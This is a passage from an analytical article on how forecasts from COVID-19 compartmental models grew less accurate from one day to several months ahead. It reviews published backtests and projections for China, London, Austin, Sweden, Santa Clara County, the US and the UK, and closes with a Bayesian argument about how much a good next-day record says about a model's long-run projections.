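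Suppose a forecaster receives no data after day $T$ and runs the model forward for $h$ days. On each day the active count grows by a true factor $g_k = 1 + \beta - \gamma$, while the model uses a forecast factor $\hat g_k$. If the starting count is right, the ratio of the forecast to the true count is the product of the daily ratios:

$$\frac{\hat I(T+h)}{I(T+h)} = \prod_{k=1}^{h} \frac{\hat g_k}{g_k}$$

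If the forecast factor is 3 percent too high every day, the forecast after $h$ days is too high by a factor of $1.03^h$, which is 1.23 after 7 days and 2.4 after 30.

Independent daily errors grow much more slowly. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln \frac{\hat I(T+h)}{I(T+h)} = \sum_{k=1}^{h} e_k, \qquad e_k = \ln \frac{\hat g_k}{g_k}$$

If the $e_k$ are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their sum over $h$ days has variance $h\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. The standard deviation grows more slowly than $h$ because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. With typical daily errors of 3 percent, the forecast is typically off by 8 percent after 7 days and 18 percent after 30.

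An error in β usually compounds daily. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, active cases grow by a factor of 1.20 a day. If a modeller estimates β at 0.336, which is 12 percent too high, the estimated factor is 1.236 and the next-day forecast is 3 percent too high. With the same estimate, the 30-day forecast is more than double the true count.

Daily refitting can make errors in β hard to notice. The estimate may be too high on Monday and too low on Tuesday, so the next-day misses look random. But a 30-day forecast made on Monday uses Monday's estimate throughout, and its error compounds for 30 days. Next-day misses that alternate between high and low therefore don't guarantee that long forecasts will be accurate.

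The error grows even faster if β is changing and the forecaster holds it constant. Suppose β falls by 0.01 a day from 0.3, as it might after a lockdown, and γ stays at 0.1. Holding β at 0.3 makes the next-day forecast only 0.8 percent too high. After 30 days, active cases have grown to 3.4 times their starting number, but the forecast is 237 times the starting number.

The table gives each forecast as a multiple of the true count. It also includes a forecast that starts from a count 3 percent too high but uses the right growth factors.

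| Source of error | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting count 3% too high | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Independent daily errors of about 3% (typical size) | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| Growth factor 3% too high every day | 1.03 | 1.23 | 2.4 |
| β held at 0.3 while it falls by 0.01 a day | 1.008 | 1.27 | 70 |

The forecast with the smallest next-day error is the worst at 30 days. These calculations leave out the factor $S/n$, which would slow the forecast growth and limit the overshoot, but only after the forecast had predicted that a large share of the population would be infected.

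### A backtest at 7 and 28 days

*Backtesting the predictability of COVID-19* measured how forecast errors grew with the horizon during the early outbreak. It refitted an SEIRD model each day, using only past counts, to forecast cumulative confirmed cases in 253 regions, mostly countries, and used persistence as the benchmark. The horizons were whole weeks because many regions report fewer cases at weekends. The shortest was therefore seven days, and the study has no next-day results.

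They scored the forecasts by the root mean squared logarithmic error:

$$\text{RMSLE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ln(1+\hat y_i) - \ln(1+y_i)\right)^2}$$

Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined when a count is zero. On this scale, a forecast of twice the reported count has about the same error as a forecast of half the count. An error of $e$ means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of roughly $\exp(e)$.

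The table gives approximate errors for the SEIRD model and a simpler growth rule in regions with at least 100 cases. The two methods had similar errors.

| Period, 2020 | 7-day error | As a factor | 28-day error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | 1.3 | 3.7 | 5 | 148 |
| Mid to late March | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| June | 0.1–0.2 | 1.1–1.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

A factor of 148 was probably not typical even in early March. Few regions had reached 100 cases by then, so a handful of runaway forecasts could dominate the squared errors.

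The 28-day error was almost four times the 7-day error in both parts of March. The same error repeated every day would quadruple the total error on the logarithmic scale between day 7 and day 28, while independent daily errors would only double it. The March errors therefore grew as if the forecasts had used a wrong growth rate throughout. In early March, an error of about 20 percent in each day's growth factor would have produced both the 7-day and 28-day errors.

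The improvement by June was partly due to the slowing epidemic, since the benchmark's error also fell. The SEIRD model and the growth rule were both better than persistence for most of the period.

In regions with very few recorded cases, however, the SEIRD model did worse at 28 days than persistence, which the researchers did not intend as a reasonable forecast. The SEIRD model reliably did better than persistence once a region had about 1,000 cases. It probably did poorly before then because the researchers had to fit six parameters, including the population size, to a short series of small counts. Many combinations of values match such a series but imply very different growth over the next month. This supports the objection that Liao and colleagues raised to the method of Chen and colleagues.

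### Simulated epidemics and the first wave in London

*A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) forecast deaths in London from March to July 2020, one to four weeks ahead. It used a harder benchmark, persistence for weekly deaths rather than for cumulative cases.

They tested two methods built on the same SEIRD equations, with 16 age groups. One was a conventional compartmental model, which simulates the epidemic with random variation and keeps the parameter values whose simulations are closest to the data. The other was a physics-informed neural network, which is penalised during training for departing from the SEIRD equations and for missing the training data, so it learns to reproduce the equations' solutions for many parameter values. For each forecast, a statistical search then finds the parameter values that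 best match the reported counts.

Rama and colleagues first tried both methods on simulated epidemics with a basic reproduction number of 1.5 or 2.0. The table shows the average absolute error divided by the benchmark's error at the same horizon. Values below 1 mean the error was smaller than the benchmark's.

| Epidemic and method | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated (1.5), compartmental | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
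| Simulated (1.5), neural network | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| London, compartmental | 2.03 | 2.88 | 4.03 | 4.34 |
| London, neural network | 2.12 | 2.21 | 2.64 | 2.85 |

In the simulated epidemic, both methods improved relative to the benchmark as the horizon lengthened, because the benchmark's error grew faster than theirs. Repeating last week's number is a poor four-week forecast of an epidemic that is rising or falling steadily. As Rama and colleagues point out, the two methods' own forecasts did not necessarily become more accurate.

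In London, by contrast, both methods already had about twice the benchmark's error at one week, and the gap grew with each additional week. Around the peak, they forecast about twice the reported deaths one week ahead and four to seven times the reported number three or four weeks ahead.

The likely reason is that the equations described the simulated epidemics accurately but not the one in London. The simulated data came from the same equations that the two methods used, with a constant transmission rate. Britain went into lockdown in late March 2020, but neither method used any information about restrictions or changes in behaviour. Each estimated a single basic reproduction number from all the data so far, with more weight on recent weeks, so it could not represent a sudden drop in transmission, and the resulting overestimate compounded as the horizon lengthened.

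Limiting the data to the last five weeks, and weighting those weeks equally, reduced the neural network's average error from 2.5 to 2.3 times the benchmark's but made little difference to the compartmental model. Rama and colleagues kept both methods simple to make the comparison fair, and they tested only one real wave. A model with a changing transmission rate would probably have done better. Still, a fixed rate was common in early 2020, and the London result shows that such a model can be less accurate than a trivial forecast, by a margin that grows with the horizon.

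### International forecasts of deaths up to twelve weeks ahead

The forecasts that research groups published in real time were usually more elaborate. Friedman and colleagues reviewed 386 forecasting models and found only eight that covered at least five countries, forecast deaths at least four weeks ahead and kept a public archive of dated forecasts. For forecasts released in July 2020, the median error on cumulative deaths rose from 1.8 percent at one week to 24.6 percent at twelve weeks. (They abbreviate this measure as MAPE, although it is a median.)

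These errors are consistent with a persistent mistake in the growth rate. If a forecast of cumulative deaths is 1.8 percent too high after one week and gains another 1.8 percent every week, it is 24 percent too high after twelve. The close match may be a coincidence, because the figures pool many countries and models, but independent weekly errors would have produced only about a 6 percent error.

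In the published version of their article, Friedman and colleagues reported the same measures for seven models released in October. The median error was smaller at one week (1.0 percent) but larger at twelve weeks (26.9 percent). An error of 1 percent a week, compounded over twelve weeks, would have reached only 13 percent. The winter wave of 2020–21 probably explains the larger twelve-week error. Many of the models did not include seasonal effects and forecast flat or falling deaths for the northern winter, but deaths rose sharply.

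Both sets of figures somewhat understate the error at short horizons. Friedman and colleagues moved each forecast curve up or down to match the reported deaths on the day of its release. This was reasonable because the groups used different data sources, but it also removed any error in the starting level. The study also doesn't report the error of a simple benchmark. If a country's cumulative deaths rose by a third in twelve weeks, a persistence forecast would have been 25 percent too low, about as inaccurate as the median forecast.

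Individual models also differed widely from these averages. Among the July forecasts, IHME's model, which includes an SEIR component, had a median error of 23.7 percent at twelve weeks, while Imperial College London's SEIR model had 98.8 percent. Friedman and colleagues, who made the comparison, worked at IHME. Imperial's projections also assumed that mobility and restrictions would stay as they were, but the comparison treated these projections as forecasts. Part of Imperial's error may therefore come from changes in mobility and restrictions.

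Errors also varied by region. At six weeks, the July forecasts had a median error of 6.3 percent in high-income countries and 34.8 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. In many African countries the main uncertainty was whether a large outbreak would happen, and a model that got this wrong could be off by a very large percentage.

### US forecasts and their benchmark

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test of weekly death forecasts. It covers 28 models that regularly submitted forecasts for US states between April 2020 and October 2021. It uses the weighted interval score to compare them with a baseline, a persistence forecast with intervals around it.

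The average score was about 76 percent worse at four weeks than at one, less than the doubling that independent weekly errors would produce. Much of the one-week error was probably reporting noise, which affects a forecast at any horizon but does not accumulate. Deaths also lag behind infections, so many of the people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected at the time of the forecast.

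The baseline's score worsened faster than the models' scores, rising 96 percent from 35.8 to 70.1. Eleven models had a better average score than the baseline at one week, and 19 did at four weeks. The best score was 30 percent lower than the baseline's at one week and 43 percent lower at four. So the models' forecasts became less accurate at longer horizons but more useful relative to persistence. Coroneo and colleagues found a similar reversal between their parabola and the CDC's ensemble, as did Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher with their Euler forecast.

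A one-week test would therefore have underrated some of these models, just as a next-day test can overrate a model whose growth rate is wrong. Relative to persistence, the London models became less accurate with each added week of the horizon, while many of the American models became more accurate. A short-range comparison with persistence could not have shown whether a model would improve or worsen against it at longer horizons.

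Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states. Their scores at that horizon were 2.9 to 4 times as bad as at one week, with no clear difference between scores at 8 and 20 weeks. Errors in forecasts of weekly deaths cannot grow indefinitely, because deaths rise and fall in waves. Once a forecaster no longer knows whether a given week will be near a peak or between waves, a more distant week is not much harder to forecast. Scores worsened mostly because forecasts were too low, which suggests that the models did not allow enough for new waves.

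Intervals may also become less reliable as the horizon lengthens. In *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) forecast weekly cases in US states from June 2020 to December 2022. Their models were neural networks, rather than compartmental models, and were trained on other diseases and simulated outbreaks. All eight versions had a smaller average error than persistence, by 7 to 22 percent. The intervals had nearly the right coverage at one week but widened too slowly, so coverage had fallen below the stated level by four weeks. By contrast, Cramer and colleagues found that coverage changed little between one and four weeks for most of the American death forecasts.

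### Hospital forecasts for Austin

Few studies have scored the same compartmental model both one day and several weeks ahead. Sudhakar and colleagues did so for the University of Texas model of the Austin area, which local officials used when setting restrictions. The 246 forecast releases date from August 2020 to April 2022, after the early outbreak.

Sudhakar and colleagues subtracted the actual number from each forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. They then compared the errors when the number was rising with those when it was falling, judged by its average daily percentage change over the previous 14 days. The table shows the average errors implied by their regressions.

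| Outcome and period | 1 day | 5 days | 10 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients, falling | 20 | 21 | 25 | 43 |
| Hospital patients, rising | 29 | 39 | 63 | 169 |
| Intensive-care patients, falling | 12 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| Intensive-care patients, rising | 17 | 22 | 30 | 74 |
| Daily deaths, falling | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Daily deaths, rising | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The errors are measured in numbers of patients, so their importance depends on how many people were in hospital. An excess of 20 patients is 4 percent of 500 but 20 percent of 100. Because the errors in the regressions are not percentages, they cannot be compared directly with the next-day errors of 3 percent from early 2020.

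The next-day forecast of hospital patients was surprisingly poor. A persistence forecast, which repeats the latest count, would be 20 patients too high only if the number fell by 20 in a day. In rising periods it would tend to be too low, while the model was 29 too high. The model's forecasts may not have started from the latest reported count, or its definition of a hospital patient may have differed from the data's.

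In falling periods, most of this error was a constant excess that hardly grew over ten days, like the error of a forecast that starts from the wrong count. Rising periods had an additional error that grew quickly. The difference in error between rising and falling periods was 9 patients at one day, 38 at ten days and 126 at twenty. It more than tripled between ten and twenty days, whereas a constant daily addition would only have doubled it. This happens when a model extends a surge that is about to slow. Friedman and colleagues give the general reason that people and governments reduce contact when deaths rise, so exponential growth seldom lasts, but few transmission models included that response.

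At one day, the difference between rising and falling periods was small enough to be due to chance, so a next-day test would have detected the constant excess but missed the much larger problem during surges. Sudhakar and colleagues call the predictability of the errors "shocking", because a forecaster could have known from past data whether numbers were rising and corrected for it. But whether numbers were rising or falling explained only 12 percent of the variation in the 20-day hospital errors, so a correction would have removed the average excess and left most of the error in individual forecasts. The result is also probably less certain than the statistical tests suggest. A new version of the model was released every two or three days on average, so successive 20-day forecasts covered largely the same period and their errors were not independent.

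### Whether the Austin errors condemn compartmental models

Sudhakar and colleagues conclude that their findings "apply to all compartmental models generated from sets of differential equations". Their data cannot support such a broad claim because they evaluated only one model in one metropolitan area and did not compare it with a simple benchmark or a different type of model. They suggest several causes of the errors, including the assumptions that everyone within a group mixes equally and that nobody enters or leaves the population. But they did not test whether changing any of these assumptions reduced the errors.

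The American death forecasts provide a better test, because many types of model forecast the same outcome. Cramer and colleagues divided each model's score by the baseline's, adjusting for how hard its forecasts were. IHME's model scored 0.79, so its error was 21 percent smaller than the baseline's. A version of GLEAM, which combines travel between regions with compartments inside each region, scored 0.77. Two other SEIR models did worse. DELPHI, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, scored 0.99, and a model from the University of California, Los Angeles, scored 1.37. The Los Alamos growth model scored 0.85. The compartmental models' scores differed more from one another than the better ones did from the growth model's score.

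The direction of the errors also varied. The Austin model forecast too many hospital patients during surges, but the American models generally forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. Friedman and colleagues also found that two SEIR models released in October 2020, DELPHI and the Los Angeles model, were 9 and 10 percent too low at six weeks. The equations therefore do not always produce an upward bias.

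A weaker version of the criticism has some support. Osthus and colleagues write that more flexible statistical and machine-learning models have often outperformed mechanistic models (those that represent how a disease spreads) in real-time exercises. The results from Austin and London also suggest that forecasts go badly wrong when a model assumes current transmission will continue through a change in behaviour. But a compartmental model does not have to assume this. For example, the SIRD model with daily changing rates was better than its constant-rate versions at forecasting US deaths more than ten days ahead.

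## How projections of peaks and totals turned out

A long-range projection can be wrong because the model described the epidemic badly or because an assumed condition, such as a lockdown, ended. Only the first is a fault in the model. Often both happened, and published results do not always show how much each contributed to the error.

### China's turning point on 17 February 2020

Chen and colleagues defined the turning point as the day when the transmission rate β falls below the removal rate γ, so that the number of active cases starts to shrink. They put it at 17 February 2020, which was the correct day according to the National Health Commission's *Feb 17* (2020), *Feb 18* (2020) and *Feb 19* (2020).

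| Date | New cases | Discharges and deaths | Active at end of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | 2,048 | 1,530 | 57,934 |
| 17 February | 1,886 | 1,799 | 58,016 |
| 18 February | 1,749 | 1,960 | 57,805 |

The rates for 17 February, calculated from the counts in the last row, are 0.030 for β and 0.034 for γ. A day earlier, β was still slightly higher than γ.

Chen and colleagues write that their model predicted the date of the turning point three days in advance, on 14 February, although they mention data up to 15 February in the caption of their graph. They did not make the forecast public at the time, and posted the first version of the paper on 28 February, eleven days after the turning point. They may well have made the forecast in time, but the only evidence is their own account.

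Even if they did, its horizon was only two or three days, and the two rates were already close. On 11 February, β was 0.047 and γ was 0.037, excluding the clinically diagnosed cases that Hubei added the next day. With β falling and γ rising, anyone could have expected them to cross soon. Getting the exact day also took some luck. The active count rose by only 82 on 17 February, so if 83 more patients had gone home that day, the peak would have been on the 16th.

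### The final total and the end of the Chinese epidemic

The first version of the paper used data up to 20 February and projected a total of fewer than 80,000 cases. China already had 75,465 by then, according to the National Health Commission's *Feb 21* (2020), so the paper was projecting fewer than 4,535 more. Most of those had occurred by the time the paper appeared. China Daily's *Feb 27*, a copy of the official briefing, gives 78,497 cases for 26 February.

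A later version, which used data up to 2 March, projected "around 80,000" cases when the count had already reached 80,151, so only the first version can be considered a forecast of the total.

The count passed 80,000 on 1 March, two days after the paper appeared. By the end of the month it was 81,554, including 806 people infected abroad, according to the National Health Commission's *April 1* (2020). Without these imported cases, which the model was not meant to cover, the total was 80,748. A projection of 80,000 was 0.9 percent below that total, and it implied 14 percent fewer new cases after 20 February than the actual 5,283.

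That is still a good result for a forecast of several weeks, but it did not require a compartmental model. There were 889 new cases on 20 February, and a forecaster who assumed that the daily count would fall by 16 percent a day would also have predicted a total of 80,000.

Chen and colleagues projected that the epidemic would end about six weeks after its peak, or around 30 March. The projection was very accurate when judged by new domestic cases. All 48 new cases on 30 March were imported, according to the National Health Commission's *March 31* (2020), and there was one domestic case the next day. But the group's program ran until nobody was infected, and at the end of March China still had 1,313 active cases that were not imported, about 2 percent of the peak.

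The projection assumed that control policies would stay in place, and the Wuhan lockdown lasted until 8 April, so the outcome was a fair test of the model's dynamics. The model passed, but the test was easy because new cases had been falling for more than two weeks when the data ended.

Other compartmental models did worse under the same lockdown. The model fitted to reports up to 17 February projected 86,763 cases by 2 May, with a 95 percent interval starting at 86,067. To reach even the lower bound, China would have needed about 140 new cases a day from the end of March, when it was reporting fewer than 50. *Forecasting and Evaluating Multiple Interventions for COVID-19 Worldwide* cites a modified SEIR model that put the peak in new cases at 7 February, only two days late by WHO's data, but projected 122,122 cases in total, which was 51 percent too high.

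*COVID-19 infection and recovery in various countries* (2020) describes another complex SEIR model that fitted the early Chinese data accurately and then overpredicted the spread after 12 February. The lockdown continued in this case, but the model assumed fixed rates. The article attributes the overprediction to changes in those rates over time, especially the recovery rate.

A model can also produce a reasonable total for the wrong reason. According to *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation*, an SEIR model with rates taken from clinical studies could fit the Chinese data if its population was about 88,000. In such a model, the epidemic ends because there is no one left to infect. Taken literally, this implies that China could have lifted every restriction in March without a second wave.

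### Before and after the inflection point

Chen and colleagues made the first version of their projection after the inflection point, the day when new cases peak and the cumulative curve begins to flatten. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how much this timing matters in *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data*. They compared seven growth curves, four statistical methods for estimating the reproduction number and five compartmental models on data from Shanghai and six other Chinese cities and provinces.

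For Shanghai, each model was fitted to the first 10, 20 or 30 days of a 40-day series starting on 20 January, and scored on the remaining days. The city's inflection point was on 31 January, two days after the shortest fitting period ended. The table shows the root mean squared errors, in cumulative cases, for most of the models.

| Model | Type | 10 days of data | 20 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
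| SIR | Compartmental | 3,200 | 281 | 43 |
| SEIR | Compartmental | 11,000 | 184 | 35 |
| SEIR-AHQ | Compartmental | 10,000 | 84 | 17 |
| SEIR-QD | Compartmental | 5,100 | 16 | 6.0 |
| SEIR-PO | Compartmental | 7,200 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| Logistic | Growth curve | 120 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Gompertz | Growth curve | 25 | 34 | 6.2 |
| Richards | Growth curve | 65 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Exponential growth | Statistical | 112 | 85 | 68 |
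| Maximum likelihood | Statistical | 61 | 268 | 101 |
| Time-dependent reproduction number | Statistical | 148 | 12 | 11 |

Shanghai had only a few hundred cases, so with ten days of data every compartmental model must have forecast far too many. Ten days later, the errors of the two best compartmental models were several hundred times smaller. Having fewer days left to forecast explains only part of that improvement.

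Yang and colleagues conclude that no model was reliable before the inflection point. Although the Gompertz curve had an early error of only 25 cases, other growth curves had errors of up to 448 cases on the same data, and nobody could have known in advance which curve to trust.

Some models erred in the same direction more consistently than others. The logistic curve underestimated the total in all nine Chinese tests, and the Gompertz curve overestimated it in all nine. Yang and colleagues suggest using the two as lower and upper bounds. In their tests, this worked for Austria, Norway and South Korea, but Malaysia's count rose above the upper bound, probably because a second wave had begun. The maximum likelihood method greatly overestimated the total in all seven Chinese places. The exponential growth method underestimated the total with early data and overestimated it with late data.

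The plain SIR and SEIR models failed because their rates were constant while people in Shanghai were changing their behaviour. The three extended models allow for such changes. SEIR-QD moves people out of the susceptible group as they begin to protect themselves and puts infected people in quarantine, SEIR-PO separates people who know about the disease from those who do not, and SEIR-AHQ adds groups for quarantined and hospitalised people. But the data from before the inflection point contained too little information about how strong these effects were. SEIR-AHQ, for example, has twelve parameters and was fitted to only ten days of data.

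Yang and colleagues also divided the smallest final total in each model's 95 percent range by the largest. For SEIR-QD with ten days of data, the ratio was 0.00012, so the largest plausible total was more than 8,000 times the smallest. Users could at least see from this range that the projection was useless. For the ordinary SEIR model, the ratio was 0.76, so its projections were fairly consistent with one another, but they were wrong by about 11,000 cases.

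The comparison was retrospective, and the same five researchers had developed SEIR-QD, one of the two compartmental models they recommend, so their results may favor that model. This concern applies less to their results for the other four models and the growth curves, which show the same improvement after the inflection point.

### Hospital beds in Wuhan

Hospitals need to know the size of the peak before it comes. In *A real-world data validation of the value of early-stage SIR modelling*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested how well a modified SIR model could have projected the demand for beds in Wuhan. They estimated the model's rates from eight stages of the outbreak, the last ending at 12,800 cumulative cases, and assumed public health measures were 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent effective.

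Actual demand peaked at 37,746 beds on 18 February 2020. This is the number of active cases, since the group assumed that every active case occupied a bed. The table shows the projected number of beds on that day for six of the eight stages.

| Cumulative cases when rates were estimated | 30% effective | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,191 | 851 | 510 | 170 |
| 400 to 800 | 8,526 | 6,090 | 3,654 | 1,218 |
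| 800 to 1,600 | 26,786 | 19,133 | 11,480 | 3,827 |
| 1,600 to 3,200 | 12,995 | 9,282 | 5,569 | 1,856 |
| 3,200 to 6,400 | 52,764 | 37,689 | 22,613 | 7,538 |
| 6,400 to 12,800 | 82,278 | 58,770 | 35,262 | 11,754 |

Projections based on fewer than 800 cases were at least 77 percent too low. One later projection, 37,689 beds, was almost exactly right. But in every row the number of beds is proportional to the share of transmission assumed to remain under the measures (70, 50, 30 or 10 percent). Projections from either of the last two stages could therefore match the peak with the right assumed share, which nobody knew in January.

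The projection of 22,613 beds was 40 percent too low at the peak but had the lowest root mean squared error over the whole period, at 10,727 beds. The projection that matched the peak had an error of 15,558 beds.

Much of the early underestimate came from how the model calculated infections. Unlike an ordinary SIR model, it gave each susceptible person a fixed daily chance of infection, calculated from recent new cases, no matter how many people were already infected. With data from the day Wuhan reached 100 cases, that chance was 0.0005 percent, or about 55 diagnosed cases a day in a city of 11 million. The model therefore projected a nearly constant number of new cases each day and could not reproduce exponential growth. Its failure is weak evidence about SIR models in general.

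Hubei's new case definition also contributed by adding clinically diagnosed patients to the peak. Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that very early SIR modelling is "relatively accurate" and useful for decisions. Their results support this only if the user of the model already knows how effective the public health measures will be.

### Intensive care and deaths in Sweden

Swedish planners had a similar problem with intensive-care beds, but the projections for Sweden were mostly far too high. Gerlee, Jöud and colleagues (2022), in *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, found 23 articles and reports from 2020 with projections for the country. Only 12 passed their check for bias. They added four reports from Sweden's public health agency that had failed the check, because these had influenced policy.

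Seven sets of projections of the number of intensive-care patients in the Stockholm region had MAPEs ranging from 14 to 931 percent. The two lowest, 14 and 22 percent, came from versions of the same model. The more accurate version used data up to the end of May, well after the peak, and the other used data up to the peak. Gerlee and colleagues calculated the error over the whole period each model covered, so these figures partly measure how well the models fit data they had already used.

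The four projections from before the peak had errors of 224, 346, 868 and 931 percent. With errors this far above 100 percent, the models must have greatly overestimated the number of patients. These large errors fit Yang and colleagues' finding about the inflection point. But projecting later did not guarantee accuracy. A report that the public health agency published in mid-May had an error of 277 percent. The agency had not calibrated its bed projections to the Swedish data.

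The results for cumulative deaths were less extreme. Four of the five models had errors between 18 and 49 percent, and the fifth was off by 390 percent, although it forecast only one week. The only two studies in the review that had measured their own accuracy were the best and the worst at forecasting deaths, so a published validation did not guarantee a good projection.

According to the abstract, four forecasts were acceptable, with errors below 20 percent. But two of them had errors of 22 and 23 percent, which are acceptable only under the 30 percent limit in the article's methods. Gerlee and colleagues could not score projections of total infections, because Sweden initially tested only people admitted to hospital with severe symptoms.

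It is hard to tell how many of these errors came from faulty model equations. Gerlee and colleagues believe that most of the studies were scenario analyses, not forecasts. If a study assumed that Swedes would barely reduce their contacts, its overestimate may have come more from that assumption than from the equations. But many authors did not make clear whether they were offering scenarios or forecasts. One article intended to create scenarios used "predict" or "prediction" 16 times, so readers could reasonably have taken its results as forecasts.

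### Santa Clara County after restrictions eased

Childs, Kain and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions*, evaluated an SEIR model they had built for Santa Clara County, California, in March 2020. They refitted it every week from 1 April to 24 June, using only the deaths reported up to that date. The model had one value for transmission under the county's stay-at-home order. The researchers stated clearly that their forecasts assumed this value would not change, which makes it easier to identify why the forecasts failed.

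The early estimates were unstable. On 15 April the effective reproduction number was estimated with high confidence to be below 1. After another week of data, in which deaths were higher, the estimated range included values above and below 1, consistent with either growth or decline. By 27 May the estimate had settled at 0.64, with a 95 percent interval of 0.57 to 0.71.

The abstract reports that models fitted between 22 April and 27 May accurately predicted the dynamics through June. This somewhat overstates their accuracy. The 22 April forecast was so uncertain that almost any outcome would have been consistent with it. Forecasts of deaths were too high about as often as too low from late April to mid-May, but after that they tended to be too low. For cases, Childs and colleagues write that every projection failed to capture the later trajectory. Most predicted a decline, but reported cases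 began to rise in late May. The June fits projected that the epidemic would fade out by the end of the month.

The main reason was that the assumption of constant distancing no longer held. The county relaxed its order on 4 May according to the article's results section, but in June according to the abstract. The model could not detect the change quickly because it was fitted only to deaths, which in the model occurred on average about 23 days after the first symptoms. As a result, its estimate of the reproduction number was very precise in late May, just as cases started to rise.

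Childs and colleagues used the same model, with the fit from 22 April, to project what would happen if the county dropped all measures on 1 June. They projected a second peak around 5 July and a median of 6,140 deaths, with a 95 percent range of 546 to 19,494. The county did not drop all its measures, so nobody can check these numbers, but the model correctly projected that less distancing would bring the epidemic back. It could represent the summer rise in its equations but did not include a forecast of how people and officials would behave.

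### The United Kingdom at three to twelve months

A dynamic causal model of the British epidemic extends the SEIR structure to include people's responses to the epidemic, such as isolating themselves, and has 60 parameters. *Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology* (Bowie and Friston, 2025) assessed the model's accuracy up to a year ahead. This was not an independent evaluation, because Friston led the model's development and he and Bowie had published several of its earlier forecasts.

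They fitted the model to data up to the end of September in each of four years and compared its projections with the cumulative counts since February 2020. The table shows the size of the errors, in percent, after 3, 6 and 12 months.

| Data up to September | Cases | Deaths | Hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.9 / 1.9 / 5.2 | 3.1 / 2.3 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 0.5 / 1.4 |
| 2021 | 12.8 / 39.0 / 50.3 | 5.4 / 6.1 / 14.5 | 1.8 / 8.0 / 31.1 |
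| 2022 | 0.0 / 27.3 / 63.5 | 4.2 / 0.8 / 11.7 | 0.8 / 19.2 / 57.3 |
| 2023 | 13.9 / 14.0 / 14.2 | 14.1 / 15.4 / 17.1 | 23.9 / 25.9 / 28.8 |

The table leaves out the direction of the errors because the article contradicts itself about it. The 2022 case projections were too low according to the article's formula, but too high according to its text.

The results for 2020 are very accurate, even though most of the deaths counted by October 2021 occurred after the data ended. But they do not show what the model could have forecast in 2020. Bowie and Friston estimated the parameters from the early data alone, but they used the model structure they had arrived at by November 2023. They had chosen it by comparing many versions on data from the whole pandemic, including the winter wave it was supposed to predict. They acknowledge that this might explain the high accuracy.

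The errors for 2023 are hard to interpret because they are measured on cumulative totals. Britain had recorded about 230,000 COVID-19 deaths by then, so a 14 percent error is around 32,000 deaths. Only 14,023 people died of the disease in the following twelve months. Most of the error must therefore have been in the model's estimate of earlier deaths, which makes it a poor measure of the forecast's accuracy.

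The forecasts the two published in advance are a better test. In 2022 they projected 53.4 million confirmed cases and 1.87 million hospital admissions by October 2023, counted from the start of the pandemic. The actual figures were 24.7 million and 0.86 million. The projection of deaths was 44 percent too high. Part of the error in cases arose because fewer people took tests after April 2022, when free testing ended for most of the population. But the drop in testing cannot explain why projected admissions were also more than twice the actual number, so the model probably overestimated the spread or severity of the disease too.

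Assumptions about new variants also failed. Bowie and Friston blame the errors of the 2021 model partly on the alpha variant and the wave of winter 2020–21, but the data already included that wave. The omicron variant, which spread from late 2021, is a more likely cause.

Their forecast for the year from October 2023 was much better for severe disease. It was 7 percent too high for registered deaths and 22 percent too high for admissions, but it projected more than twice the actual number of confirmed cases. These figures depended on a small change to one parameter, the effectiveness of contact tracing, from 29 to 25 percent at the start of the forecast. Without that change, the model would have projected 9,857 deaths, which is 30 percent too low, instead of 14,940.

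## How much next-day accuracy should count for a long-run projection

A small parameter change raised Bowie and Friston's projection of British deaths by half. The same change would probably have made almost no difference to a forecast for the following day, so a good next-day record could not have shown which projection to believe. Such a record should count for less the more easily a model with a wrong long-run projection could have matched it.

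### What a next-day test can rule out

Anyone can check a next-day forecast within a day or so, but a projection of an epidemic's final size may take a year to check, by which time the decisions that depended on it have been made. Repeated misses in the same direction also help locate a fault, since a wrong starting count produces a steady percentage error over the coming week and a wrong growth rate produces a growing one. If a model cannot follow an epidemic from one day to the next, there is little reason to trust its projection for the next six months.

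For these reasons, a failed next-day test should be taken seriously, but a pass is weaker evidence about a model's long-run behaviour. Suppose a model with sound long-run behaviour passes the test 99 percent of the time, and an unsound one passes 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. A failure multiplies them by 0.01/0.20, or one twentieth.

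A model's results on successive days are not independent. An unsound model that passes on Monday because the count is growing slowly will pass on Tuesday for the same reason. China's cumulative count in early March 2020 was an extreme case, growing so slowly that a forecast of no new cases was off by only 0.15 percent. Twenty passes in a row therefore multiply the odds that a model is sound by less than the factor of about 70 that would apply if the days were independent.

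Poor next-day accuracy can also mislead if the count is noisy. The Los Alamos prediction intervals for New York did badly on next-day deaths but much better on deaths two weeks ahead.

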